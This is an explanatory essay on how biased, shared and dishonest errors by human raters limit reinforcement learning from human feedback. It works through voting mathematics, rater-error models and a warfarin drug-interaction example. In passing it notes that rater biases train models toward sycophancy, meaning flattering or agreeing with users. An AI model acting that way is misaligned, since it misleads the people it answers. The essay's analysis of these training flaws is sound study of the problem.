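# Biased and dishonest human raters as a limit on collecting feedback for AI training

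## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or whether its tone suits the person asking. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the AI model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release.

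The people who make the comparisons are called raters, though the literature also calls them annotators, labelers, judges and evaluators. Raters get tired, share prejudices and blind spots, and some don't really do the work. Developers still want millions of their judgements. Only some of the mistakes average out in a sample that large, and most of the debate is about which ones remain and what to do about them.

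### From a click to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that can continue a text but does not yet reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a large Meta model that has had only its first training on bulk text completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with governors, senators and scraps of web page. Developers first fine-tune such a model on examples of questions with good answers, and then bring in the raters.

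In a comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. In Anthropic's early work, raters used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert points out that the developers reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two before training on it. So the judgement of a rater who can hardly tell the answers apart counts as much as that of a rater who thinks one of them is dangerous.

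Next the developers fit a reward model to these votes. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer. The developers adjust the model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

After that, the raters are no longer involved. The AI model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the AI model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from the version they started with. This penalty is a standard part of the method as described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). The raters' wrong judgements reach the AI model only through the score, where they can't be distinguished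 from correct ones.

The same survey traces the approach to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, who trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-stage recipe for language models in 2022. RLHF has since become one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the result, developers now also train directly on the check. They also use AI models as raters, in proportions that Lambert describes as unknown for the latest systems. Human comparisons matter most for tasks where a program cannot check the result.

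### What a split vote is worth

In a hypothetical case, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A correctly states, in two flat sentences, that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the patient should ask a pharmacist for an alternative. Answer B is longer and sounds completely sure. It wrongly states that ibuprofen is perfectly safe at normal doses and gives a tidy explanation of why.

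Suppose that 100 raters compare the two, and 60 choose A. To turn this into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and makes the chance that a rater prefers A depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of one half. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. To find the gap behind a 60/40 vote, set the left side to 0.6. Then 1 + exp(−gap) = 1/0.6, so exp(−gap) = 0.4/0.6, and the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In general, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is about 1.10 for a 75/25 vote and 2.20 for a 90/10 vote.

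Fitting the reward model gives the same number. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A being chosen is 0.6. With 6,000 votes for A and 4,000 for B, it is again lowest at 0.6, and the gap is still 0.41. More votes in the same proportion make the estimate more precise but don't change it.

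The scores must also fit on one scale. If raters prefer A to B by 60/40, and B to C by 60/40, the two score gaps add up to 0.81 and the formula predicts a 69/31 vote for A over C. Real preferences may not behave like this, and Lambert lists failures of transitivity among the ways practice departs from theory. A real dataset also spreads its votes over many prompts, so the reward model has to rely on whatever features of a text tend to win. If confident answers tend to win, the model rewards confidence, possibly even on questions no rater saw.

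The 40 votes for B could be noise around a single underlying scale of quality. This reading fits *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which presents the Bradley-Terry formula as a model of how a "noisy or unreliable" labeler produces answers. The votes could also come from people who want something different from an answer or, if the majority is mistaken, from people who know the subject. The gap is 0.41 in each case, because the formula doesn't include who voted or why.

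### Three kinds of error

Random error is a mistake that is independent from one rater or answer to the next, such as misreading the name of the drug or clicking on the left instead of the right. If 1,000 raters all know that A is correct, but each has a one-in-ten chance of choosing B by mistake, A gets about 900 votes and a reward roughly 2.2 higher than B's. The mistakes make the gap much smaller than it would otherwise be, but in a pool of this size they have practically no chance of making B the winner unless raters make them about half the time or more.

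Shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction on the same kind of item. Most people don't know how warfarin and ibuprofen interact, so they have to judge answers by other cues, like length and confidence. If 600 of the 1,000 raters mistake confidence for knowledge and choose B, the reward gap is 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer, and adding 9,000 raters from the same population would not change that. None of these raters has been careless or dishonest. Lambert reports several such tendencies in preference data, including that raters favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting, answers with a good opening, and answers that agree with or flatter the user (sycophancy).

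Dishonest rating covers any answer that does not report the rater's own judgement, and its effect depends on what the rater does instead. Take a pool in which 80% of honest raters would choose A, and let a fifth of the pool be dishonest:

- If the dishonest fifth click at random, A's share falls from 80% to 74%. The signal is weaker but still points the right way.
- If they are saboteurs who deliberately pick whichever answer they think is worse (and are as good at telling as everyone else), A's share falls to 68%. A majority of such people would reverse the result.
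- If they all paste the question into the same chatbot, and the chatbot prefers B, A's share falls to 64%. This is dishonest in origin but in the data it behaves like a shared error, because one system's mistake turns up under many names.

Raters can also misreport strategically. A rater might know that answer A is correct but vote for B because they want the model to sound bolder in general. Such a rater uses the comparison to influence the model instead of judging the two answers.

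Dishonest raters and honest but uninformed ones call for different remedies. A developer can try to identify a rater who clicks at random, but screening for dishonesty won't help when 600 honest raters miss a drug interaction they have never heard of.

### What "correct" means

All of that assumed that A was the right answer. This is a fairly safe assumption for the warfarin question, because the drugs interact the same way whatever raters believe, and a pharmacologist could check the answer without consulting them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also assumes that outputs have some quality that is knowable in theory, even if a rater cannot see it straight away. An error is then a mismatch between the rating and the fact. Developers can measure such errors with reference items, which are questions whose right answer is known independently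 of the rater pool.

Many comparisons have no right answer that anyone could look up. Lambert, for example, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side. A rating of these poems can still be wrong in a narrower sense. The rater may have misclicked or not read the poems, or the raters may have answered faithfully but have different tastes from the people who will use the model. For matters of taste, a "correct" rating is a true report of a preference, from a pool of raters that resembles the people whose preferences are supposed to count. The developer has to decide who those people are, because rating data can't settle that question.

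The right answer is harder to define for questions of value. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggest that it could be the answer a person would give after having their biases pointed out, with access to all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they liked, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. By this standard, a rater's snap moral judgement is mistaken if the rater would reject it after such reflection. But nobody can observe this answer, and Irving and Askell doubt that real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of processes, have a well-defined one. They add that the right answer can vary between communities. For example, in an experiment where one player gives money to another and hopes to get some back, returning at least half may be right in one community but not in another. They also expect some disagreements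 between people and cultures to persist even after ideal reflection.

A single comparison usually mixes all of this together. Irving and Askell give the example of an AI system trained to say things, for which the "better" statements might include that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants and that many people dislike rain. In the warfarin case, a rater may choose B because it is friendlier and explains its reasoning. They are right that B is friendlier, but the reward model is still trained on a preference for the answer that could cause a bleed. Written instructions can tell raters to put accuracy before tone, but a rater who cannot tell which answer is accurate can judge only the tone.

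Even a rater who judges a comparison perfectly only ranks one answer above another. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be false.

### Why developers want so many comparisons

One comparison gives at most a yes or a no about one pair of texts, and the reward model needs enough comparisons to cover everything that users might ask. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers go back to raters as the model changes. Meta, for example, collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes data collection as a "critical bottleneck" of the whole method.

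Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, considered how many people and human judgements it would take to train an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They did not claim to know, but they could not rule out thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. They reasoned that more samples mean less noise and more safety, so a developer who is unsure of the number should want a lot.

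That was a guess about the future, with a range of a factor of ten in either direction, but the industry has already reached it in headcount. OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, for the news site 404 Media. We can't tell from the number of contractors how many comparisons they make, and some of them do other work, such as reviewing their colleagues.

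Irving and Askell's two ranges work out to about a thousand interactions per person, whether one compares their low ends or their high ends. A large dataset therefore does not contain millions of independent opinions. If a rater favours confident prose, that bias may enter the data hundreds of times, and if most other raters share it, it appears throughout the data.

There are roughly four views on how much biased and dishonest raters matter and what developers should do about them. On the averaging view, most mistakes are independent enough that a large pool of mediocre raters will still get the answer right. On the shared-error view, raters make the same mistakes on the same items, so beyond some point extra judgements only measure the mistake more precisely. On the better-raters view, developers should spend money on selecting, training and checking raters, and on correcting ratings against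 items with known answers. On the better-questions view, some comparisons are too hard even for good raters, so developers should change the task to one people can do reliably.

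## The case that individual errors average out in a large pool

On the averaging view, a developer needs only raters who are right somewhat more often than they are wrong and who make their mistakes independently. Such people are cheap and easy to find, so a developer that doubts its raters should hire more of them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right. He assumed that one of two options is correct and that each voter picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number n of raters, the majority is right whenever more than half of them are:

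P(majority right) = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k they are. The formula gives these chances of a correct majority:

| Each rater is right | 11 raters | 101 raters | 1,001 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 51% of the time | 53% | 58% | 74% |
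| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% of the time | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A larger pool is more accurate when raters are right more than half the time. Adding two raters to an odd-sized pool can change the majority only if it was decided by one vote, so the earlier votes can be treated as a tie that the last rater broke. If raters are right 60% of the time, the chance that the last rater was wrong and both new raters are right is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The chance that the last rater was right and both new raters are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The new pair is therefore more likely to correct the result than to make it wrong. When raters are right less than half the time, the reverse is true, and the best pool is a single rater.

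The 60% could also describe a pool in which most people don't know the answer. Suppose four-fifths of the raters guess at random and one-fifth know the answer. A rater drawn from this pool is right 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of the time, so the majority of 101 raters is still right 98% of the time. The guesses cancel out, and the informed minority decides the vote. Averaging can therefore work even when most raters can't judge a hard question, as long as they guess at random.

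### What random error costs

Suppose that raters would give answer A a share s of the votes if nobody slipped, and that a fraction h of the votes then flips at random. A's share becomes

s(1 − h) + (1 − s)h = 1/2 + (1 − 2h)(s − 1/2)

So A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2h, and it changes sign only if h is above one half. In the earlier example, a fifth of the pool clicked at random and half of those clicks were right by chance, so h was 0.1 and the lead shrank from 30 points to 24.

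A smaller lead is harder to tell apart from chance. The random scatter in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of votes, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2h)² times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead as clearly as the original one. That is 1.6 times as many at h = 0.1, 4 times at h = 0.25, 25 times at h = 0.4, and 2,500 times at h = 0.49. Collecting more comparisons can make up for random error as long as h is below one half, but at one half no amount of data is enough.

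In practice, the number of extra comparisons needed to offset these errors seems modest. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise levels between 0.05 and 0.2, which would require 1.2 to 2.8 times as many comparisons as error-free labels. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers got their best results on a well-known Anthropic dataset by assuming that 10% of its labels were flipped. They chose that figure for the model it produced and didn't count actual errors, but it falls in the same range.

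Developers can also undo the shrinkage in the scores. One method works with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the AI model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the usual loss on each comparison with

corrected loss = [(1 − h) × loss for the recorded choice − h × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2h)

When the loss is averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong choice cancel, leaving the loss on clean data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, who proposed the correction in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), assume that the developer knows h. But in practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

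Random flips still do damage when the amount of data stays fixed. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a set of safety comparisons, trained models on each version and tested them on clean data. Every method got worse as the flips increased, plain DPO sharply and the corrected versions more slowly. This fits the formula, which implies that a developer would need about six times as much data to offset 30% flips, and *CompassDPO* added none.

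### Finding the good raters without an answer key

A majority vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way of estimating each rater's error rates from the votes alone, with no reference items. It became very popular for combining crowdsourced answers, and many researchers still treat it as the baseline for newer methods, according to *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018). It needs several raters to judge each item. For comparisons it works like this:

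1. For each item, take the majority's choice as the provisional right answer.
2. Mark every rater against the provisional answers. Each rater gets two error rates, one for choosing B when A is right and one for choosing A when B is right.
3. Work out afresh how probable it is that A is right on each item, this time weighting each vote by that rater's error rates.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

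Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Each vote multiplies the odds that A is right by the chance of that vote if A is right, divided by the chance of the same vote if B is right. If one rater who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time vote for B, the majority favours B. But if the two answers were equally likely before the votes, the odds for A are now (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1, so A has an 80% chance of being right.

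The method also works with some dishonest raters. A person who always clicks the left-hand answer does so whichever answer is right, so the ratio is 1 and the vote has no effect. A saboteur who is wrong 80% of the time is useful, because their vote for B multiplies the odds for A by four.

It may seem odd that anyone can grade raters without knowing the answers, but the rates at which raters agree with each other contain the information. If two raters are right with probabilities a and b, and err independently, they agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the items. The 90% rater agrees with each of the 60% raters on 58% of items, and the two 60% raters agree with each other on 52%. Three raters give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies. Only one set of accuracies above one half fits, and it is 90%, 60% and 60%. (The mirror image, 10%, 40% and 40%, fits equally well, so the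 developer has to assume that raters are generally better than chance.)

Alternating between steps 2 and 3 can lead to a poor solution if the starting guess is bad. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, solved this by calculating a good starting point first, and proved that the result improves with more data at nearly the best possible rate. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, had already proved an optimal rate for a modified version of the alternation, though their comparison with majority voting showed the method's pitfalls as well as its advantages.

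At best, the share of wrong answers falls exponentially as more raters judge each item. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, show that reducing that share to ε takes more than (1/I) × log(1/ε) raters per item, where I measures how informative the average rater's vote is. If raters are right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02, and each tenfold cut in the error takes roughly a hundred more raters per item, compared with about ten more if they are right 80% of the time.

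These guarantees depend on the Dawid-Skene model of how raters err. The model assumes that once you know an item's right answer, knowing one rater's vote doesn't help you predict another's. It also assumes that a rater has the same error rates on every item with the same right answer, so none of those items is harder or more misleading than the others.

### How fast a trained model improves

In RLHF, votes are spread over many prompts, and much of the averaging happens while the developer fits the reward model. Theorists measure the result by how much less true reward the trained model earns, on average, than the best possible model would.

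Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the shortfall can shrink in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features the reward depends on. At that rate, four times as many comparisons halve the shortfall. If random flips at rate h make a dataset only as informative as a clean one (1 − 2h)² times its size, they multiply the shortfall by 1/(1 − 2h), which is 2 at h = 0.25.

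The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer.
- Raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to that true reward.
- The comparisons cover the kinds of answer that matter.
- The developer trains pessimistically, marking down answers that resemble little in the data.

The last of these, pessimism, is essential. Zhu and colleagues construct cases where, without it, the expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more however large n becomes, since the model selects answers that look good only because hardly anyone rated them.

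The second assumption matters most for biased raters. The theorem defines the "true" reward as the one that raters' choices follow. If most raters prefer confident errors, then confident errors have a high true reward, and a model that learns to produce them has no shortfall. Ye and colleagues give a formula for the shortfall that covers cases where the assumed model is wrong. One part of it comes from sampling noise and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The other part depends on how badly the model fits. More comparisons don't reduce it, and it is zero only if both the reward model and the formula for raters' choices are correct.

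A newer theorem, from Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, is about how well training generalizes from some prompts to others. It takes the true reward of every answer as known, so it has no rater error to average out. The shortfall also shrinks as n^(−1/2), but here n is the number of prompts, and the rate does not depend on the number of features. The theorem again assumes a linear reward, and it assumes that a growing set of prompts soon covers almost every feature that a new answer could have. Li, Yi and colleagues warn that a model trained this way will reproduce societal biases in its data.

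### Fifteen million forum votes

The best experimental evidence for collecting more feedback comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. They used votes from public forums instead of paid raters. They first trained a model on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gave the best results. They then built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and used them to train reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Irving and Askell had about this many human judgements in mind, and these came from people with no training as raters and no rating instructions.

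More data helped on tests with definite answers, though on some of them the benefit depended on the model's size. On three sets of pairs in which the worse answer was well written but contained planted errors, missed the point or was incomplete, all three models improved steadily, and their loss fell as a power of the amount of data. Six other tests covered mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The largest model improved on all six, the middle one improved weakly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest failed to generalize to any.

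Wang and colleagues also checked whether close votes made worse training data. Pairs separated by only one or two votes should contain more random error than pairs separated by eleven or more. Models trained on the two groups scored 59.4% and 60.5%, respectively, on questions with known answers, and 63.1% and 62.5% at predicting human preferences. On two other benchmarks, the scores differed by four or five points, in opposite directions. This is roughly what we would expect if individual errors average out, since noisy votes are then nearly as useful as clean ones when there are enough of them.

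On all three tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling as the amount of data grew, and sometimes it rose. The tests used choices by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, ratings by trained annotators, and judgements by GPT-4.

They attribute this mainly to style. Early in training, the reward model picked the right answer 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. As the data grew, its accuracy rose in the cases where the shorter answer had won and stayed about level in the others. The model at first treated length as a sign of quality and later learned not to. If the people and AI systems judging the subjective tests still reward length, a model that no longer does will score worse on those tests.

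As the data grew, the model's preference for longer answers fell towards that of the forum's voters, who also favoured longer answers, but less strongly. The added data therefore mostly reduced bias that the model had introduced. Nothing in this process would push the model's preference below the level in the votes.

Style also doesn't explain the whole result. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model generally beat the middle one on the subjective tests, but extra data still didn't improve results. They call this an open question. The adjustment made hardly any difference for the trained annotators, so length can't be why that curve is flat. The researchers suspect that the preferences of forum voters and the test raters also differ in other ways. They conclude that progress on subjective questions depends less on more data of this kind than on better ways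 of collecting and modelling preferences.

Training on forum votes first still helped. After further training on about 7,000 careful human comparisons, the largest model's accuracy on mathematics pairs was 77%, compared with 70% without the forum votes. When the further training used a different set of 800,000 comparisons, accuracy was 83% with the forum votes and 79% without them. Accuracy at predicting human preferences also rose, by two points with the first set and one point with the second.

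### The need for independent errors

Condorcet's theorem, the flip formula and the Dawid-Skene method all require raters to make their mistakes independently. If the two weaker raters in the earlier example rely on the same rule of thumb and always give the same answer, they form the majority on every item. The Dawid-Skene method starts from their answers, estimates that both are always right and that the 90% rater is right only 58% of the time, and stops there because the votes are consistent with these estimates. More items would only make the estimates more precise. Whether errors average out therefore depends on how often real raters are wrong on the same items.

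## The case that shared errors set a limit no amount of data removes

Raters can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that correlate people's votes even in a secret ballot: they see the same evidence, have learned the same concepts and methods, and work under the same conditions. If one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Raters who compare the two warfarin answers all read the same confident explanation, and few of them know any pharmacology. On the shared-error view, such mistakes are common enough to limit how much adding raters can help.

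### The error of an average

The limit is easiest to derive for ratings on a numerical scale. Suppose raters score an answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and their scores contain two kinds of error. The first is a constant error b that all raters share, for example because they all overrate fluent text. The second is a deviation specific to each score, which averages zero over many answers and has variance s². Two raters' deviations on the same answer have correlation c, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Mistakes that raters share on one answer, but that go the other way on the next, therefore count towards c.

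To get the variance of the average of n scores, add up the n individual variances, each s², and the n(n − 1) terms for pairs of different raters, each cs², then divide by n². Adding the square of the common lean gives

mean squared error = b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards cs² instead of zero. This leaves an error floor of b² + cs², the error that remains however many judgements a developer collects from the same pool in the same way.

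The formula also shows how many independent raters would give an equally precise average. This effective number of raters is n/(1 + (n − 1)c), and it never exceeds 1/c. The table takes b = 0.5 and s = 2:

| Raters | Mean squared error if c = 0 | Mean squared error if c = 0.1 | Effective number if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
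| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.65 | 10 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is only 0.1, the average rating from an unlimited pool is no more accurate than the average from ten independent raters. This effective number of raters doesn't account for the shared bias b. If ten independent raters all overrate fluent text by half a point, their average will also be half a point too high.

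Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for sources whose errors are jointly normal, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Researchers have since applied the formula to AI models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and counted as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges with a correlation of 0.21 counted as 3.51. Treating those ten votes as independent would understate the variance of their average by a factor of about 2.85. Human raters may well be less correlated than these judges, because AI models learn from much of the same text.

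### When the majority is wrong

Comparisons produce votes instead of scores, and the limit then works differently. Suppose that on 80% of items each rater is right with probability 0.6. On the other 20%, a shared bias cuts this to 0.4, perhaps because the worse answer is longer and sounds more certain. Raters have no other errors in common. One rater is then right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, and majorities do as follows:

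| Majority of | Right on ordinary items | Right on biased items | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 11 raters | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 101 raters | 98% | 2% | 79% |
| 1,001 raters | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

Condorcet's theorem applies to each kind of item separately. With more raters, the majority becomes almost always right on the ordinary items and almost always wrong on the biased ones, so overall accuracy can't exceed 80%. Going from 11 raters to 101 adds about 14 points, and adding raters beyond that can't add much more than one point.

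A more general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same limit. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which circumstances lead people towards the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer. According to the entry, larger groups tend to be more reliable, but this limit means that even huge groups are fallible.

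Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, finds that shared causes of error limit a majority's accuracy only if they can push the voters' accuracy below chance. If the bias had cut accuracy to 0.55 instead of 0.4, the errors would still be correlated, but a majority vote of 1,001 voters would be right on over 99.9% of the biased items.

This makes the correlation between votes a poor guide to the error floor. In the example above, the correlation is only about 0.026, yet even an unlimited pool gets a fifth of the items wrong. If raters were instead right 80% of the time on half the items and 64% of the time on the rest, the correlation would be slightly higher, at about 0.03, but the majority in a large enough pool would be right on every item. For comparisons, the important number is the share of items on which most raters choose the wrong answer.

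### Two explanations for the same votes

In this example, a developer who has only the votes can't tell which items are biased. With enough raters, the votes on every item split about 60/40, and the majority is wrong on a fifth of the items. The votes would look the same if there were no bias and the majority were always right.

More votes don't help when two explanations predict the same votes. In the warfarin case, 60% of raters chose answer B, the confident and mistaken one. One explanation is that a good answer is an accurate one, and B's confidence misled the raters. The other is that a confident tone is part of what makes an answer good, and the raters judged correctly. Both explanations predict the same 60/40 split, so by Bayes' rule each vote for B multiplies the odds between them by 0.6/0.6, and each vote for A by 0.4/0.4. Both ratios are 1, so even a million votes would leave the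 odds unchanged. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the right explanation.

If the two accounts' predictions differed even slightly, more votes would eventually show which was correct. For example, if one predicted that 60% of votes would go to B and the other predicted 59%, it would take around 22,000 votes, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the correct one.

If the developer assumes nothing about the bias, two accounts can predict the same votes even over thousands of different prompts. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but apply it to the sum of an answer's true quality and their bias towards it. The 60/40 vote then means that B's sum is 0.41 higher than A's. B could be better by 0.41, with no bias, or worse by 1, with a bias of 1.41 in its favour. The same is true of every prompt, so any theory of what is good can fit all the votes, given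 some pattern of bias.

To choose between these theories, a developer needs information from outside the votes. We know how warfarin and ibuprofen interact, so we reject the idea that B is the better answer. An assumption about the bias can also help. For instance, a developer who assumes that raters are biased only towards length, and equally so on every topic, can compare answers of the same length. But if that assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

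### Gaikwad's theorem

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to prove the case against scale as a theorem about RLHF. The gap in the title is the difference in true reward between the best possible model and the trained one.

The theorem is about an artificial set of prompts. On most of them, all answers are equally good and raters choose at random. The remaining fraction α are hard, and on these one answer has a true reward of 1/2 + γ and the other 1/2 − γ. Raters choose the better answer on hard prompts with probability 1/2 − ε, which is worse than chance. In one of two possible worlds, the first answer is better on every hard prompt, and in the other, the second is. The developer can buy Q comparisons and must then choose.

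According to the theorem, if 8αQε² is below a small constant, the developer loses at least γ/5 in one of the two worlds. The proof compares the votes that the worlds would produce. On a hard prompt, raters choose the first answer with probability 1/2 − ε in one world and 1/2 + ε in the other. When ε is small, these are hard to tell apart, and a vote provides at most 8ε² units of information about which world is the real one. About αQ of the comparisons fall on hard prompts, so the total is at most 8αQε². From this, Gaikwad concludes that the developer's chance of picking the wrong world, in the worse of the two cases, is at least

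½ × exp(−8αQε²)

This bound falls to zero as Q grows. If a tenth of the prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, it is about 18% after 125 comparisons and 0.02% after 1,000. The bound falls much more slowly when the bias is rare and subtle. If one prompt in a thousand is hard and ε is 0.01, bringing it down to 18% takes 1.25 million comparisons. So the proof supports the claim that a developer needs roughly 1/(αε²) comparisons to reliably tell the two worlds apart.

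Some of the paper's claims go beyond this. In the abstract, Gaikwad says that any learning algorithm needs "exponentially many samples", and gives their number as exp(nαε²). But n is itself the number of samples, and the exponential in the proof describes how fast the guaranteed error shrinks. Gaikwad adds in the discussion that RLHF alone can't guarantee alignment regardless of scale, which doesn't follow from a theorem about a limited number of comparisons.

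The constants differ between versions of the paper, and the figure of γ/5 is too high when hard prompts are rare. A wrong choice means a loss of 2γ on a fraction α of the prompts, so the developer can't lose more than 2αγ, which is less than γ/5 if α is below 0.1. The argument does support a loss of αγ × exp(−8αQε²), which is small when hard prompts are rare.

Gaikwad allows one way around the limit. If something flags the hard prompts, the developer can concentrate on them and find the right answers with about 1/(α(γ − ε)²) comparisons. Gaikwad describes this number as matching the lower bound, so the flag does not reduce an exponential number of comparisons to a manageable one. The proof also changes the assumption about raters, because its procedure follows the majority on flagged prompts and works only if the bias is too weak to reverse the raters' preference. The raters in the first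 theorem prefer the worse answer, so with them the procedure would choose wrongly on every hard prompt. A developer who knew that raters were worse than chance on those prompts could reverse the votes, but a flag alone doesn't provide that information.

Gaikwad points out that a flag computed only from the votes can't help, because it adds no information to them. The paper suggests instead using statistical tests, probes that change one feature of an answer, and people who pass on cases they find unreliable. Flags will also miss some cases. If 1% of prompts are hard and the flag catches half of them, the developer has to go through 200 prompts, on average, for each hard prompt it catches.

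The gap would become permanent with a small change to the model, in which raters choose the first answer with probability 0.6 in both worlds. The votes would then contain no information about which world is real. For any Q, the chance of a wrong choice would stay at one half, and in one of the worlds the developer would lose at least αγ on average. This is the identification argument again, and it supports the paper's title better than the theorem does.

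*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proves that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the number of random comparisons needed to rank m items grows roughly as m log m, but if they depart from it at all, the worst case grows as m². In simulations with 500 items, a departure of 0.01 raised the requirement from 19,412 comparisons to 387,241. The requirement is still finite, so the result doesn't establish a limit that no amount of data removes, though it could be mistaken for one. Oddly, the paper's formula for the number of comparisons gives a larger requirement as the departure gets smaller, so developers shouldn't use it to set a budget.

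### How much the limit matters

People who favour scale can accept that shared errors set a floor on the error rate and argue that the floor is too low to worry about. If only 1% of items mislead most raters, the limit on accuracy in the voting example is 99%. A majority vote of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, so a larger pool would remove nearly all of the remaining errors. A developer with 11 raters who worried mainly about shared bias would be working on the smaller problem.

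A biased crowd can also be much more accurate than its individual members. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) measures a crowd's wisdom by how much lower its expected error is than an individual's, and derives rules for when a simple average is wise even when the judges are biased and not independent. In the numerical example above, the floor of 0.65 is less than a sixth of a single rater's error. But an expert with no bias and a variance of 0.5 would have a lower error than the crowd, however large the crowd was.

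Whether a low error floor is acceptable depends on which items are biased. If the biased 1% are questions about drug interactions, a large pool of raters will get nearly all of them wrong, even though the limit on its overall accuracy is 99%. Average error does not reflect this because it counts a mistake about warfarin the same as a mistake about a poem.

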